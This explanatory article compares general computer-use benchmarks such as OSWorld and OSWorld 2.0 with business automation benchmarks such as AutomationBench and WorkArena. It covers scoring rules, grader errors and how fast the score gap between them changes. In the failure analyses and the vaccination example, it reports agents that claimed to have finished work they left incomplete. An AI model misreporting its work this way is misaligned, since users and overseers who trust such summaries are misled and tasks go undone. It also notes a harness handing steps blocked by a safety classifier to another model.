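# Why domain-specific automation benchmarks and general computer-use benchmarks disagree

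## The two kinds of benchmark and what a score consists of

A benchmark for AI agents is a fixed set of tasks and a procedure for checking whether an agent completed each one. The score is usually the percentage of tasks completed correctly. Researchers and software companies have built many benchmarks for computer work, and most are one of two kinds. General computer-use benchmarks sample many kinds of tasks, from cutting a video clip to tidying a spreadsheet. Domain-specific automation benchmarks draw tasks from one product, one industry or one kind of business process, such as keeping sales records. The same AI system can do well on one kind of benchmark and badly on the other.

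### Model, scaffold and agent

A model is the trained AI system that produces text and actions, such as a version of Claude, GPT or Gemini. It cannot click a button or open a file on its own. It needs software, called a scaffold, to pass on the task, supply a picture or description of the computer's current state, carry out the model's actions and keep a record of earlier steps. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) includes the prompts, tools and control logic in its definition of a scaffold. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also uses the word "harness". The model and scaffold together form an agent, and a benchmark score measures the agent's performance, even when an announcement names only the model. A computer-use agent operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does.

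### From instruction to percentage

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) became the standard general benchmark. It has 369 tasks on a desktop running Ubuntu, a free operating system, with everyday programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the GIMP image editor. In one task, a user who has downloaded an episode of the series *Friends* to practise listening wants the subtitles removed from the video and saved as a separate file in the same folder.

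The run begins with a configuration file that specifies a snapshot, a saved copy of the complete state of a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). The benchmark's software starts the machine from that snapshot, copies in the necessary files and opens the programs the task needs. Many tasks start in the middle of a piece of work, with documents already open, because people tend to ask for help at that point.

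The scaffold then sends the model the instruction and an observation, which may be a screenshot, an accessibility tree (a text listing of the buttons, fields and labels on the screen) or both. The model replies with a few lines of code that move the mouse, click or type. The benchmark software runs the code and returns a new observation. This repeats until the model outputs DONE or FAIL or reaches a step limit, which was 15 in the 2024 experiments. FAIL means that the task is impossible, which is the right answer for 30 of the 369 tasks.

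Xie and colleagues print a successful run of the subtitle task that took four actions. The agent first clicked at the top of the media player's window, where it assumed there was a menu, according to the comments in its code. It then opened a terminal, a window for typed commands. It used one command to extract the subtitles and another to write a copy of the video without them. The agent did most of the task with typed commands, so even a computer-use benchmark can reward knowledge of a command-line tool more than skill with a mouse.

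When the agent stops, a grader decides whether it did the task. The grader can be a program, an AI judge or a person, and in OSWorld it is a script. One function fetches the relevant evidence from the machine and another checks it. For instance, if the user wanted Amazon's tracking data gone, the script retrieves the browser's cookies and checks that Amazon's are no longer there. The agent's own report of success does not affect the result. Anthropic makes the same distinction for a flight-booking agent, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, regardless of the agent's closing message.

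The grader returns a number between 0 and 1 for each task. With N tasks and results r₁ to r_N, the published score is the average, (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N. When a task has several checks, r depends on how the grader combines them. Under full completion, also called strict or binary scoring, r is 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise. Under partial credit, r is the share of checks that pass. Xie and colleagues' definition allows a fraction for a partly achieved goal, but *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), the successor to their benchmark, describes the original's scoring as pass or fail.

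### OSWorld, its repair, and WebArena

At release, the best agent, built on GPT-4 and reading the accessibility tree, scored 12.24%. The best agent using only screenshots scored 5.8%. Humans scored 72.36%, with a median time of 112 seconds per task. They were computer science students with basic software skills who had not used the programs before, so someone who uses these programs every day would presumably score higher.

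Many of the tasks were faulty or stopped working over time. Websites changed their layout or blocked automated visitors, instructions had more than one reasonable reading, and graders rejected valid solutions. One task asked the agent to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, and a fair grader had to accept the result whether or not the spacing of the empty line between them also changed. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how a team of about ten people spent roughly two months working on some 300 reported problems before releasing the repaired benchmark on 28 July 2025. They mostly changed the graders rather than the instructions, to keep new scores as comparable with old ones as they could. The lab also began to run submitted agents itself before listing their scores as verified, because outside groups had been using their own modified copies of the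 benchmark, sometimes with altered tasks.

An OSWorld score may date from before or after the tasks were repaired. It may also cover either 369 tasks or 361, because testers may leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* website. The human baseline is still the one from 2024, so a claim that an agent has passed "human level" on OSWorld-Verified compares the agent's score on the repaired tasks with students' performance on the unrepaired ones.

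The first verified results also show how much the scaffold can matter. OpenAI's o3 model scored between 9.1% and 23.0% when used directly, depending on how many steps it had, and 56.0% inside a scaffold called Agent S2.5. Scaffolds of this type can add other models, often one that plans and another that finds the right spot on the screen, so the gain does not come from better instructions alone. Leaderboards nonetheless print one figure per agent, and *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) points out that a reader who sees that figure rise cannot tell whether the model improved, the scaffold improved, or the two suited each other better.

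*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is OSWorld's slightly older counterpart for the web. It uses self-hosted working copies of four types of website: a shop, a discussion forum, a software development platform and a content management system. Self-hosting avoids the changing layouts and blocked visits of the live web. The 812 tasks come from 241 templates and include requests such as finding out when the user last bought shampoo. Some graders compare the agent's answer with a stored one, and a few of these use a language model as judge. Other graders inspect the site's database or pages. The best agent in 2023 completed 14.41% of the tasks, and people completed 78.24%.

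### WorkArena and the domain-specific kind

ServiceNow sells cloud software that large organisations use for IT support, human resources and customer service. Its researchers and university colleagues built the *WorkArena* benchmark on that software (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024). They defined 33 tasks and filled them with different names and values to get 19,912 instances. The agent works in a web browser, where it filters and sorts lists, fills in forms, orders items from a catalogue, reads charts, searches help articles and navigates menus.

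Drouin and colleagues explain the choice with an example of a workflow, a recurring piece of business work with its own steps, rules and systems. An IT support worker who sets up accounts for new employees opens a dashboard, goes to the list of requests, filters it for their own, sorts by priority, fills in a form for each new person and orders a laptop. WorkArena tests each of these steps as a separate task. Each instruction contains all the information the agent needs, so the main difficulty is the cluttered interface, with pages whose code runs to between 40,000 and 500,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text). Scripts check the results strictly. After a form task, for example, the script queries the database for the new entry and compares its fields with the expected values.

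A domain-specific benchmark can be easier than a general one. In 2024, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 42.7% on the domain-specific WorkArena and 23.5% on the more general WebArena, using the same code base for both. Drouin and colleagues had tuned the agent's settings partly on WorkArena and not at all on WebArena, though the settings they report moved the WorkArena score by only a few points. The follow-up *WorkArena++* (2024) calls the original tasks trivial for humans and adds 682 harder ones at two further levels.

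General benchmarks can be hard too. The workflows in *OSWorld 2.0* take a person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, an expense claim, the agent has to match receipts with bank records, notice a new email that changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but fully completed 20.6% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks. "General" and "domain-specific" describe only where the tasks come from, so readers have to check length and difficulty separately.

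### Working through the screen or through APIs

Some domain-specific suites resemble OSWorld in how the agent acts. These include WorkArena and *SCUBA*, which Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) built on the customer-records software of their employer, Salesforce. Other suites have no screen, and their agents use APIs, the interfaces by which programs call each other. To change a field in a record, the agent sends a structured request instead of finding a "Save" button.

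Shepard and Salimans (2026), in *AutomationBench*, took this second route at Zapier, whose product connects business applications. Their agent has two tools. "Search" takes keywords and returns the five best matches among the descriptions of about 500 possible requests; "execute" sends a request to one of 47 simulated applications. Shepard and Salimans grant that computer use reaches more software, but they think it is much more expensive to run, so they consider APIs more practical in the near term for high-volume business work.

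"Automation" and "computer use" refer to different skills, so a score in one is only indirect evidence about the other. An agent that reads screens well may still fail to find the right API request, and an agent that never misreads a database field may be unable to drag a slider.

Benchmark tasks can differ widely in what they demand. One OSWorld task gives the agent a spreadsheet column of names with duplicates and asks it to list each unique name in a second column, in the original order. All the information is in one sheet. For spreadsheet tasks like this, the grader mostly inspects the saved file or compares it with a correct copy.

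The business task comes from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. The agent learns that the company has just closed the "Meridian Corp Platform Deal". It must mark the deal as won, notify the right team according to company policy, confirm the customer's tier, convert the currency if necessary and check for open support cases. To get this right, the agent has to work out the following:

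- The sales database contains three deals with nearly the same name, and only the one for €120,000 is correct.
- The spreadsheets hold outdated rows. The newest exchange rate is 1.30, which makes the deal worth $156,000, and the newest entry for the customer's tier is "Enterprise".
- The policy is in an email that the instruction does not point to. Enterprise deals go to the executive team, with a second notice to the escalation team if the customer has a serious support case open.
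- There is such a case, but it is filed under the customer's parent company.

The grader then makes six checks. Three require the right record and the right two emails, and the other three require that three wrong teams received no notice. An agent that gets the record and both emails right but also copies in the vice-president for sales passes five of the six. It scores 83% under partial credit and zero under Zapier's official rule, which requires full completion.

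In the spreadsheet task, the agent knows what the result should be and has to produce it. The Meridian task ends in one changed record and two emails, which are easy to produce once the agent has found out what they should contain. As a control, Shepard and Salimans wrote a separate set of simple API tasks with explicit instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 97% on these tasks but 1.5% on the benchmark itself, so evidently sending requests was not the obstacle.

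### Two numbers for one model

By late 2026 the leading models are well above the old human baseline on OSWorld; *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) gives 83.4% for Claude Opus 5. On Zapier's leaderboard the highest score in any business function is 68%. Someone choosing a model may well hold one figure of each kind and need to know whether the gap between them is a fact about the model. It may not be. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, describe a score as the output of a pipeline that runs from writing the tasks, through recording and grading the runs, to reporting the result, and a difference can enter at any stage. These are the things to check, starting with the easiest:

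1. How does each benchmark count success? Even the same tasks can carry two headline numbers. Zapier requires every check to pass, whereas Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes a leaderboard on Zapier's private tasks that reports the share of objectives an agent meets without breaking a rule.
2. Who chose the tasks, and how? Builders may collect ordinary requests, or they may change and select tasks so that current models fail them, which is called hardening. Zapier hardened its tasks. Some builders also sell the software on which they test.
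3. Could the agent or its makers have had access to the test tasks or answers? A score raised in this way suffers from contamination. OSWorld's tasks and graders are public, while Zapier computes its official scores on a held-out set, meaning tasks that it keeps private so that nobody can train or tune on them.
4. Did the same agent, with the same tools, produce both numbers? On AutomationBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 9.6% to 14.3% when Shepard and Salimans replaced the search through API descriptions with just the tools each task needed.
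5. How much do results vary between workflows, and between attempts at the same one? The top score on Zapier's leaderboard is 68% for marketing and 43% for human resources. For repeated attempts the usual measure is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k independent attempts. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten has a pass^5 of only 59%.

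## How far the published scores differ

By August 2026 the best agent on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired edition of the general benchmark, completed 90.2% of the tasks. On AutomationBench, Zapier's set of business tasks, no agent completed more than 9.9% at its launch in April, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 51.3% in October. The size of the gap depends heavily on which general benchmark and which month a reader picks.

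### The headline scores

XLANG Lab keeps the official OSWorld-Verified results. Yutori, which builds computer-use agents itself, reproduces them as they stood on 7 August in its *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Steel collects the scores that developers and testers have published for the successor benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, since its launch in June. The tracking site LLM Reference does the same for AutomationBench. The score in the last row, which gives credit for unfinished work, comes from Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*.

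| Benchmark and version | Builder | Scoring rule | Score | Agent or model | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | XLANG Lab | Pass or fail | 90.2% | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | July 2026 | Yutori |
| OSWorld-Verified | XLANG Lab | Pass or fail | 86.0% | Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | Yutori |
| OSWorld 2.0, June release | XLANG Lab and collaborators | Full completion | 20.6% | Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | *OSWorld 2.0* |
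| OSWorld 2.0, August release | XLANG Lab and collaborators | Full completion | 32.0% | Muse Spark 1.3 | By September 2026 | Steel |
| OSWorld 2.0, August release with changed tasks and grading | XLANG Lab and collaborators; changes by Anthropic | Full completion | 41.7% | Claude Fable 5.1 | By September 2026 | Steel |
| AutomationBench, launch version | Zapier | Full completion | 9.9% | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Shepard and Salimans |
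| AutomationBench, private tasks | Zapier | Full completion | 51.3% | Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | LLM Reference |
| AutomationBench 1.0.6, private tasks | Zapier | Full completion | Below about 58% | Best agent overall | December 2026 | Calculated from Zapier |
| AutomationBench-AA, private tasks | Artificial Analysis, on Zapier's tasks | Share of objectives met without breaking a rule | 79.3% | Gemini 4 Neon | November 2026 | Artificial Analysis |

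The December figure for AutomationBench, about 58%, is an upper limit on the top overall score. It is the average of the best scores in six business functions, as reported by Zapier. Different agents achieved those scores, so no single agent can have reached 58% overall. If Argon's October score is still valid, the top overall score is between 51% and 58%.

The two OSWorld-Verified rows describe different kinds of agent. Fable 5 used only the screen, mouse and keyboard, while Intelligence-Indeed's agent has a larger scaffold that can also run code. In Yutori's copy of the results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 72.1% by itself and 81.5% inside a scaffold called Pointer. Most entries also come from a single run, so a lead of two or three points may not mean much.

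### OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab and its collaborators built OSWorld 2.0 because they thought high scores on the original OSWorld overstated what agents could do. The original tasks take a person about two minutes and rarely involve more than one or two programs. The new benchmark has 108 workflows, and about 70% take a skilled person more than an hour. One involves completing a student visa application form, and others use specialised software for editing video, writing music or managing academic references. Research, education and creative production make up over 40% of the set, and business and finance are only part of the rest.

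The agent works on a real desktop with access to 31 websites that the builders host themselves, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. As in the expense claim, a new message may change the task midway, or the agent may have to ask the user for a missing fact. A program simulates the user and answers from a fixed set of facts. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original benchmark.

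Each task has about 27 checks on average. Opus 4.8 passed every check on only 20.6% of tasks but earned 54.8% in partial credit. Epoch AI, a research group, plots the full-completion rate, while Steel ranks agents by partial credit.

*OSWorld 2.0* reports that the agents forgot constraints in the instructions, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and finished without verifying their work. Few of their mistakes came from clicking in the wrong place. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors. Shepard and Salimans describe similar failures on AutomationBench, where agents gave up after one unsuccessful search or processed only some of the items on a list and then reported the whole list as done. Agents seem to have much the same weaknesses in long office work whether they use a screen or an API.

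Test settings affect these scores too. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists partial-credit scores at three step limits. At 150 steps, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 46.7% and Opus 4.7 scored 20.3%, but at 500 steps both scored about 49%. In these runs GPT-5.5 could send several actions in one step and Opus 4.7 could not, which probably explains much of GPT-5.5's lead at 150 steps.

### The same model on different benchmarks

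The headline table mostly compares different models, so some of the score differences come from the models. Comparing one model's scores across benchmarks removes that source of difference, though the scaffold and tools still change.

Claude Opus 4.7 led AutomationBench at launch with 9.9%. It scored 78.0% on OSWorld-Verified, according to OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.5, as reproduced in AI Insight Log's *GPT-5.5 Launches Overnight, Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Key Programming Benchmarks*. The two scores, from the same spring, differ by 68 points. Digital Applied (2026) gives AutomationBench scores for the next two models, 15.5% for Opus 4.8 and 12.9% for GPT-5.5.

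| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, full completion | AutomationBench, full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 18.2% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 13.0% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | 20.6% | 15.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | – | 17.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 31.4% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 41.7% (changed tasks and grading) | 31.4% (with help from Opus 5) |

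In every complete row, the largest drop is between the two general benchmarks. Opus 4.7 scores 60 points lower on OSWorld 2.0 than on OSWorld-Verified, and only another 8 points lower on AutomationBench. GPT-5.5 scores nearly the same on OSWorld 2.0 and AutomationBench. If OSWorld 2.0 had been the only general benchmark in mid-2026, few people would have noticed a disagreement. The low scores in this table are mainly due to longer, harder tasks and the requirement to get every detail right.

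In the autumn, Fable 5.1 scored about ten points higher on OSWorld 2.0 than on AutomationBench, but both scores need qualification. Steel notes that Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for the OSWorld 2.0 run. On AutomationBench, the model's safety classifier, a filter that blocks requests it classifies as risky, blocked some of the steps, and the older Opus 5 carried them out instead. Zapier reports that this happened in 260 of the 657 tasks, so the 31.4% AutomationBench score reflects the work of both models.

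The way a benchmark handles refusals can affect a score considerably. When Zapier first tested Claude Opus 5.5, no second model was available to take over, and every intervention by the safeguards counted as a failure. Anthropic says this gave a lower score than the model would achieve in practice. Zapier has since rerun the refused tasks with a substitute model. A company whose setup has no substitute might still find the earlier score more informative, since a refused step would stop its workflow too.

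Gemini 4 Argon may reverse the usual order by doing far better on the business benchmark than on the general one. It fully completed 51.3% of Zapier's private tasks, and Google reports 69.2% partial credit for it on the part of OSWorld 2.0 that runs offline. Steel lists no full-completion figure for Argon, but three other agents with partial credit of 67% to 73% fully completed 28% to 32% of OSWorld 2.0's tasks, so a figure near 30% is a reasonable guess for Argon. The guess is rough because Google used only a subset of the tasks and reported the best of three runs.

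### Narrow benchmarks can be easier

Some business benchmarks are much closer to solved than OSWorld 2.0. In the airline part of τ-bench, an agent answers a simulated customer and changes bookings according to the airline's policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 82.1% on a cleaned-up version of these tasks, according to a Princeton leaderboard. The same model scored 9.6% on AutomationBench at its launch. The 72-point gap between these two domain-specific benchmarks is slightly larger than the gap between Opus 4.7's general and business scores.

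A buyer might hope that an average over many benchmarks would settle whether business work is harder. Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Messier*, pooled results from 30 benchmarks and sorted the benchmarks into five groups by type of work. The scores run from 0 to 1:

- Function calling, in which the agent picks the right tool and fills in its inputs: 0.97
- Programming: 0.80
- Screen-based tasks, including OSWorld: 0.71
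- Research and reasoning: 0.68
- Enterprise workflows, such as legal review, clinical records and customer support: 0.57

These figures seem to confirm that business work is harder, but they do not describe any one agent. For each task, Krsteski and colleagues take the success rate of whichever agent did best on it. They average these rates over the tasks in a benchmark and then average the benchmarks in a group:

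group score = mean over benchmarks of [mean over tasks of (highest success rate of any agent on that task)]

The *Messier* method counts a task as solved if any agent solves it, so its score can be well above the best agent's own. At AutomationBench's launch, Opus 4.7 solved 9.9% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 9.6%, but Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus solved. Together they solved about 16.6%, which is the score the *Messier* method would give the pair. Adding agents cannot lower this score, and can raise it both because each agent brings new skills and because each has another chance to succeed by luck.

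The groups did not have the same number of chances at a high score, because the number of agents tested varied widely. The corpus has results from 82 agents for OSWorld, but from only five for three of the seven enterprise benchmarks. Krsteski and colleagues ran those five themselves, and the strongest were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. They warn that the benchmarks, scaffolds and sources of results differ between groups, and they do not offer the averages as an estimate of progress in the field. They also point out that success on one benchmark need not represent the same accomplishment as success on another.

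One benchmark also accounts for most of the gap between 0.57 and 0.71. HarveyAI-Lab is a set of 1,000 legal tasks, each with 23 to 194 checks that an agent must pass in full. The five agents did so in 0.17% of their attempts, and this near-zero score lowers the enterprise average. The other six benchmarks average about 0.66. One of them is τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, on which seven agents succeeded in 80% of their attempts. An average that combines 80% and 0.17% is a poor predictor of how an agent will do on a particular kind of business work.

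### How quickly a gap goes out of date

AutomationBench scores rose fast in 2026. After the 9.9% in April, Opus 4.8 reached 15.5% by late May and Fable 5 reached 17.4% in June. LLM Reference lists a private-set score of 30.4% for mid-August and Argon's 51.3% for October. OSWorld-Verified scores had much less room to rise over the same months. The highest official score went from 80.4% in late April, set by a specialised model called Holo3, to 90.2% in late July.

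The leading scores were therefore about 70 points apart in April. Argon's October score is 39 points below the 90.2% from July. The gap narrowed because the top score on AutomationBench rose by about 41 points, while the top score on OSWorld-Verified rose by about 10. An agent at 90% can gain at most ten more points, so any further rise of more than ten points on AutomationBench will shrink the gap, whether or not agents also get better at general computer use.

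New benchmark versions can reopen the gap. Claude Opus 5's general computer-use score falls from 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified to 31.4% on OSWorld 2.0. Shepard and Salimans also expect to release later versions of AutomationBench, aimed at whatever weaknesses remain once agents overcome the current difficulties. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on which benchmark was most recently made harder.

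Some leaderboards are also updated less often than others. Yutori notes that by early September XLANG Lab had not updated its official OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard since 25 June, so the best partial-credit score there was still Opus 4.8's 54.8%. Anthropic had by then published 77.9% for Fable 5.1. A buyer who compared the official leaderboard with a current AutomationBench score would therefore be comparing older models with newer ones.

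Even recent scores are not always comparable. LLM Reference ranks scores from AutomationBench's 600 public tasks in the same list as scores from the private tasks, which Zapier made harder. In October, the list had Nanbeige4.3-33B at 54.2%, above Gemini 4 Argon at 51.3%. Nanbeige's developer had tested its model on the public tasks, while Zapier had tested Argon on the private ones.

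## How success is counted, and how often graders are wrong

The same agent can score very differently on two benchmarks just because they count success differently. This is the quickest cause to check, since benchmark builders usually publish their scoring rules. Measuring how often a grader is wrong takes more work, but researchers have done it for several benchmarks, including OSWorld, WebArena and WorkArena.

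### Three scoring rules

Suppose a task has n checks with results c₁, c₂, …, c_n, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Builders usually turn these into the task's result r by one of three rules:

- Full completion: r = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_n. A single failed check makes r zero.
- Threshold scoring: r = 1 if (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n) / n ≥ t, and otherwise r = 0. The builder chooses the pass mark t, for example 0.5.
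- Partial credit: r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_nc_n) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n). The weights w let some checks count for more than others, as Epoch AI notes they do in OSWorld 2.0. With equal weights, r is the share of checks that pass.

An agent's full-completion score can't be higher than its partial-credit score on the same runs, because a completed task earns 1 under both and every other task earns 0 under full completion. A threshold score can be higher or lower than the partial-credit score.

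Benchmark builders sometimes change the scoring rule inside a single grader, where leaderboard readers will not notice. When XLANG Lab repaired OSWorld, it replaced a pass-or-fail comparison of Word documents with one that returns a number between 0 and 1. It also corrected an e-book grader to average its intermediate results instead of multiplying them.

### From 90% of checks to 6% of tasks

If an agent passes each check with probability 0.9, independently of the others, its partial credit averages 90% however many checks a task has. Its chance of completing a task with n checks is 0.9ⁿ, which is 53% for 6 checks, as in Zapier's Meridian task, and 6% for 27, the average in OSWorld 2.0. To complete half of the 27-check tasks, it would have to pass each check 97.5% of the time.

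Real checks are not independent, because one mistake often causes several failures. *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026), an announcement by Simular, which builds computer-use agents, gives an example from OSWorld 2.0 in which the agent has to book vaccinations for a patient whose first name is spelt "Jeniffer". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol typed "Jennifer" four times, the booking site accepted it, and the run scored zero even under partial credit.

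Tasks also differ in difficulty, so failures cluster in the hard ones. If an agent passes every check on half of the tasks and 80% of the checks on the other half, it still averages 90%. But it fully completes just over half of the 27-check tasks, instead of the 6% expected if each check independently had a 90% chance of passing.

Both effects make full completion more common than the independent calculation predicts from the same partial credit, and they are very strong on real benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% partial credit on OSWorld 2.0 and fully completed about one task in five. If it had passed each of 27 checks independently at a 54.8% rate, it would have fully completed about one task in 11 million.

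An action that passes one check can also fail another, which lowers full completion. In the Meridian task, an agent that emails everybody fails the three checks on the wrong teams. An agent that does nothing passes those three, and so earns 50% if partial credit is the share of checks passed. In the extreme case, failures are spread across as many tasks as possible. An agent that passes 90% of checks would then complete only 40% of 6-check tasks, and could fail every 27-check task. For 27-check tasks, 90% partial credit is compatible with any full-completion score from 0% to 90%.

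The number of checks depends partly on how the builder divides up the work. Splitting one check into two that always pass or fail together doesn't change the full-completion rate, but if all checks are weighted equally, it increases that part's share of the partial credit. A benchmark with 27 checks per task is therefore not necessarily stricter than one with six.

### The same runs under different rules

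Krsteski and colleagues measured the effect of the rule directly. Three of the 30 benchmarks in their corpus had separate results for several checks per task, so the researchers could rescore the stored runs without running any agent. The three were HarveyAI-Lab and τ²-bench, the legal and customer-service benchmarks from the previous section, and TheAgentCompany, a set of 175 office tasks.

| Benchmark | Average checks per task | Full completion | At least half the checks passed | Partial credit | Failed, but passed at least 80% of checks |
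|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarveyAI-Lab | 60 | 0.2% | 30.3% | 29.3% | 8.2% |
| TheAgentCompany | 3.1 | 15.1% | 35.2% | 34.0% | 1.1% |
| τ²-bench | 1.5 | 80.0% | 98.5% | 89.2% | 0% |

When only fully completed tasks count, the legal score is close to zero and the office score is 15%. With partial credit, the scores are less than five points apart. A reader who saw only the first pair of scores might conclude that agents can do some office work but no legal work.

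Most of the legal runs were far from finished, with about 70% passing fewer than half of their checks. Only 8.2% of the runs failed while passing at least 80% of their checks, so a pass mark of 80% would still have given a score of only about 8.4%. The five models tested included the old GPT-4o and the small GPT-5 nano, so these figures are weak evidence of what the best agents can do now.

Krsteski and colleagues ranked the agents by full completion and then by partial credit, and the order hardly changed. The correlation between the two rankings was at least 0.975 on each benchmark, where 1 means the same order. But two of the benchmarks had only a handful of agents, and the researchers warn against generalising from so few.

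*OSWorld 2.0* reports full completion and partial credit for every run. Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the project, keeps an *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard with newer results, including 44.3% full completion and 77.7% partial credit for Claude Opus 5. According to Simular, that partial-credit score comes from OSWorld 2.1, the latest release, so the first row below is not strictly comparable with the rest.

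| Model | Full completion | Partial credit | Full completion divided by partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (OSWorld 2.1) | 44.3% | 77.7% | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 0.20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | 0.21 |

The last column runs from 0.20 to 0.57, so no fixed factor converts a partial-credit score into the share of tasks finished. A reader who has only a partial-credit score of 50% cannot tell whether the agent finishes an eighth or a fifth of its tasks.

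Here the scoring rule does change the order of some agents. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 on partial credit but about five points behind on full completion. In a separate study of how the agents worked, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of tasks and Opus 4.7 on 31%. GPT-5.5 evidently made some progress on more tasks but finished fewer. The order can also change between settings of a single model. When Sonnet 4.6 used maximum instead of medium reasoning effort, its partial credit rose from 33.9% to 41.5%, but its full completion fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task.

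Counting partial credit or only full completion can affect which agent looks like better value. GPT-5.5 cost about $25.50 per task and Opus 4.7 about $33.60, so GPT-5.5 earned the same partial credit for about three-quarters of the price. But Opus 4.7 cost less per fully completed task, at about $185 compared with about $196 for GPT-5.5.

Full completion also falls sharply as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the plotted models completed any workflow longer than 163 minutes, although partial credit stayed high. An agent has more chances in a long task to make a mistake that prevents full completion.

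Some domain-specific benchmarks also score both whole tasks and the subtasks within them. Dong and colleagues list HealthAdminBench, a set of healthcare administration tasks, as one example. A buyer who compares it with OSWorld-Verified should use the whole-task score, since OSWorld-Verified scores are essentially pass or fail.

### Sai's 73%

On 28 August 2026, Simular announced that its agent Sai had "a 73% success rate" on OSWorld 2.0. The next day, Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, took this to mean that roughly three-quarters of the tasks "could be handled without human intervention". On that reading, staff would only have to handle the other 27% as exceptions.

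The 73% counts partial credit. Simular labels it a partial score in a chart caption on the announcement page, last updated on 2 October, and gives a full-completion score of 28.25% beside it. Sai therefore finished about 30 of the 108 tasks. Staff would have to correct or complete about 72 of every 100 such tasks, compared with the 27 in Cross's account. Cross's mistake is easy to make because Simular calls the 73% a success rate in the announcement's main text.

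Staff would also have to find out which tasks were unfinished, and the agent's report may be wrong. In the vaccination task, Opus 4.7 made three of the four bookings, wrote that everything was booked, and earned 40% partial credit. A person who trusted that summary would have left the patient's fourth appointment unbooked.

The ranking in Simular's announcement also depends on the scoring rule, because Sai leads Claude Opus 5 only on partial credit. Simular compares Sai's 73.0% with the 70.6% that Anthropic reported for Opus 5. In Snorkel AI's own run, listed by Steel, Opus 5 scored 68.3% on partial credit but fully completed 31.4% of the tasks, about three percentage points more than Sai. The testers differed, and the benchmark releases may have too, so this does not prove that Opus 5 is better at finishing work.

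Simular reports that Sai scored 77.3% with partial credit on OSWorld 2.1, the newer release. It fully completed 41.7% of the tasks, so more than half had at least one failed check.

### How often graders reject good work

A grader can apply a clear rule and still reach the wrong verdict. To estimate how often this happens, Dong and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 158 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, spreading the sample across agents and task types. They used eight runs to practise labelling and audited the other 150.

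They sorted each run into one of four groups: the agent really failed, the grader rejected correct work, the task was impossible or broken, or the evidence was unclear. Two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model, independently labelled every run using the agent's reasoning, its actions and the screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the AI labels or each other's. These were the 74 runs on which the AI judges disagreed and 30 on which they agreed. The final labels for the other 46 runs come from the AI judges alone.

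The table counts both rejected work and broken tasks as wrong verdicts. VisualWebArena is a version of WebArena that requires the agent to understand images. AssistantBench consists of questions that the agent answers by searching the live web.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
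| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the grader marked the answer wrong. WebArena often compares an answer with a stored text, so a correct answer in an unexpected form can fail. Dong and colleagues recommend comparing answers by type and meaning instead, and cite *WebArena Verified*, a 2025 revision of the benchmark, as an example. One OSWorld task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. AssistantBench agents encountered broken search engines and tests meant to block bots.

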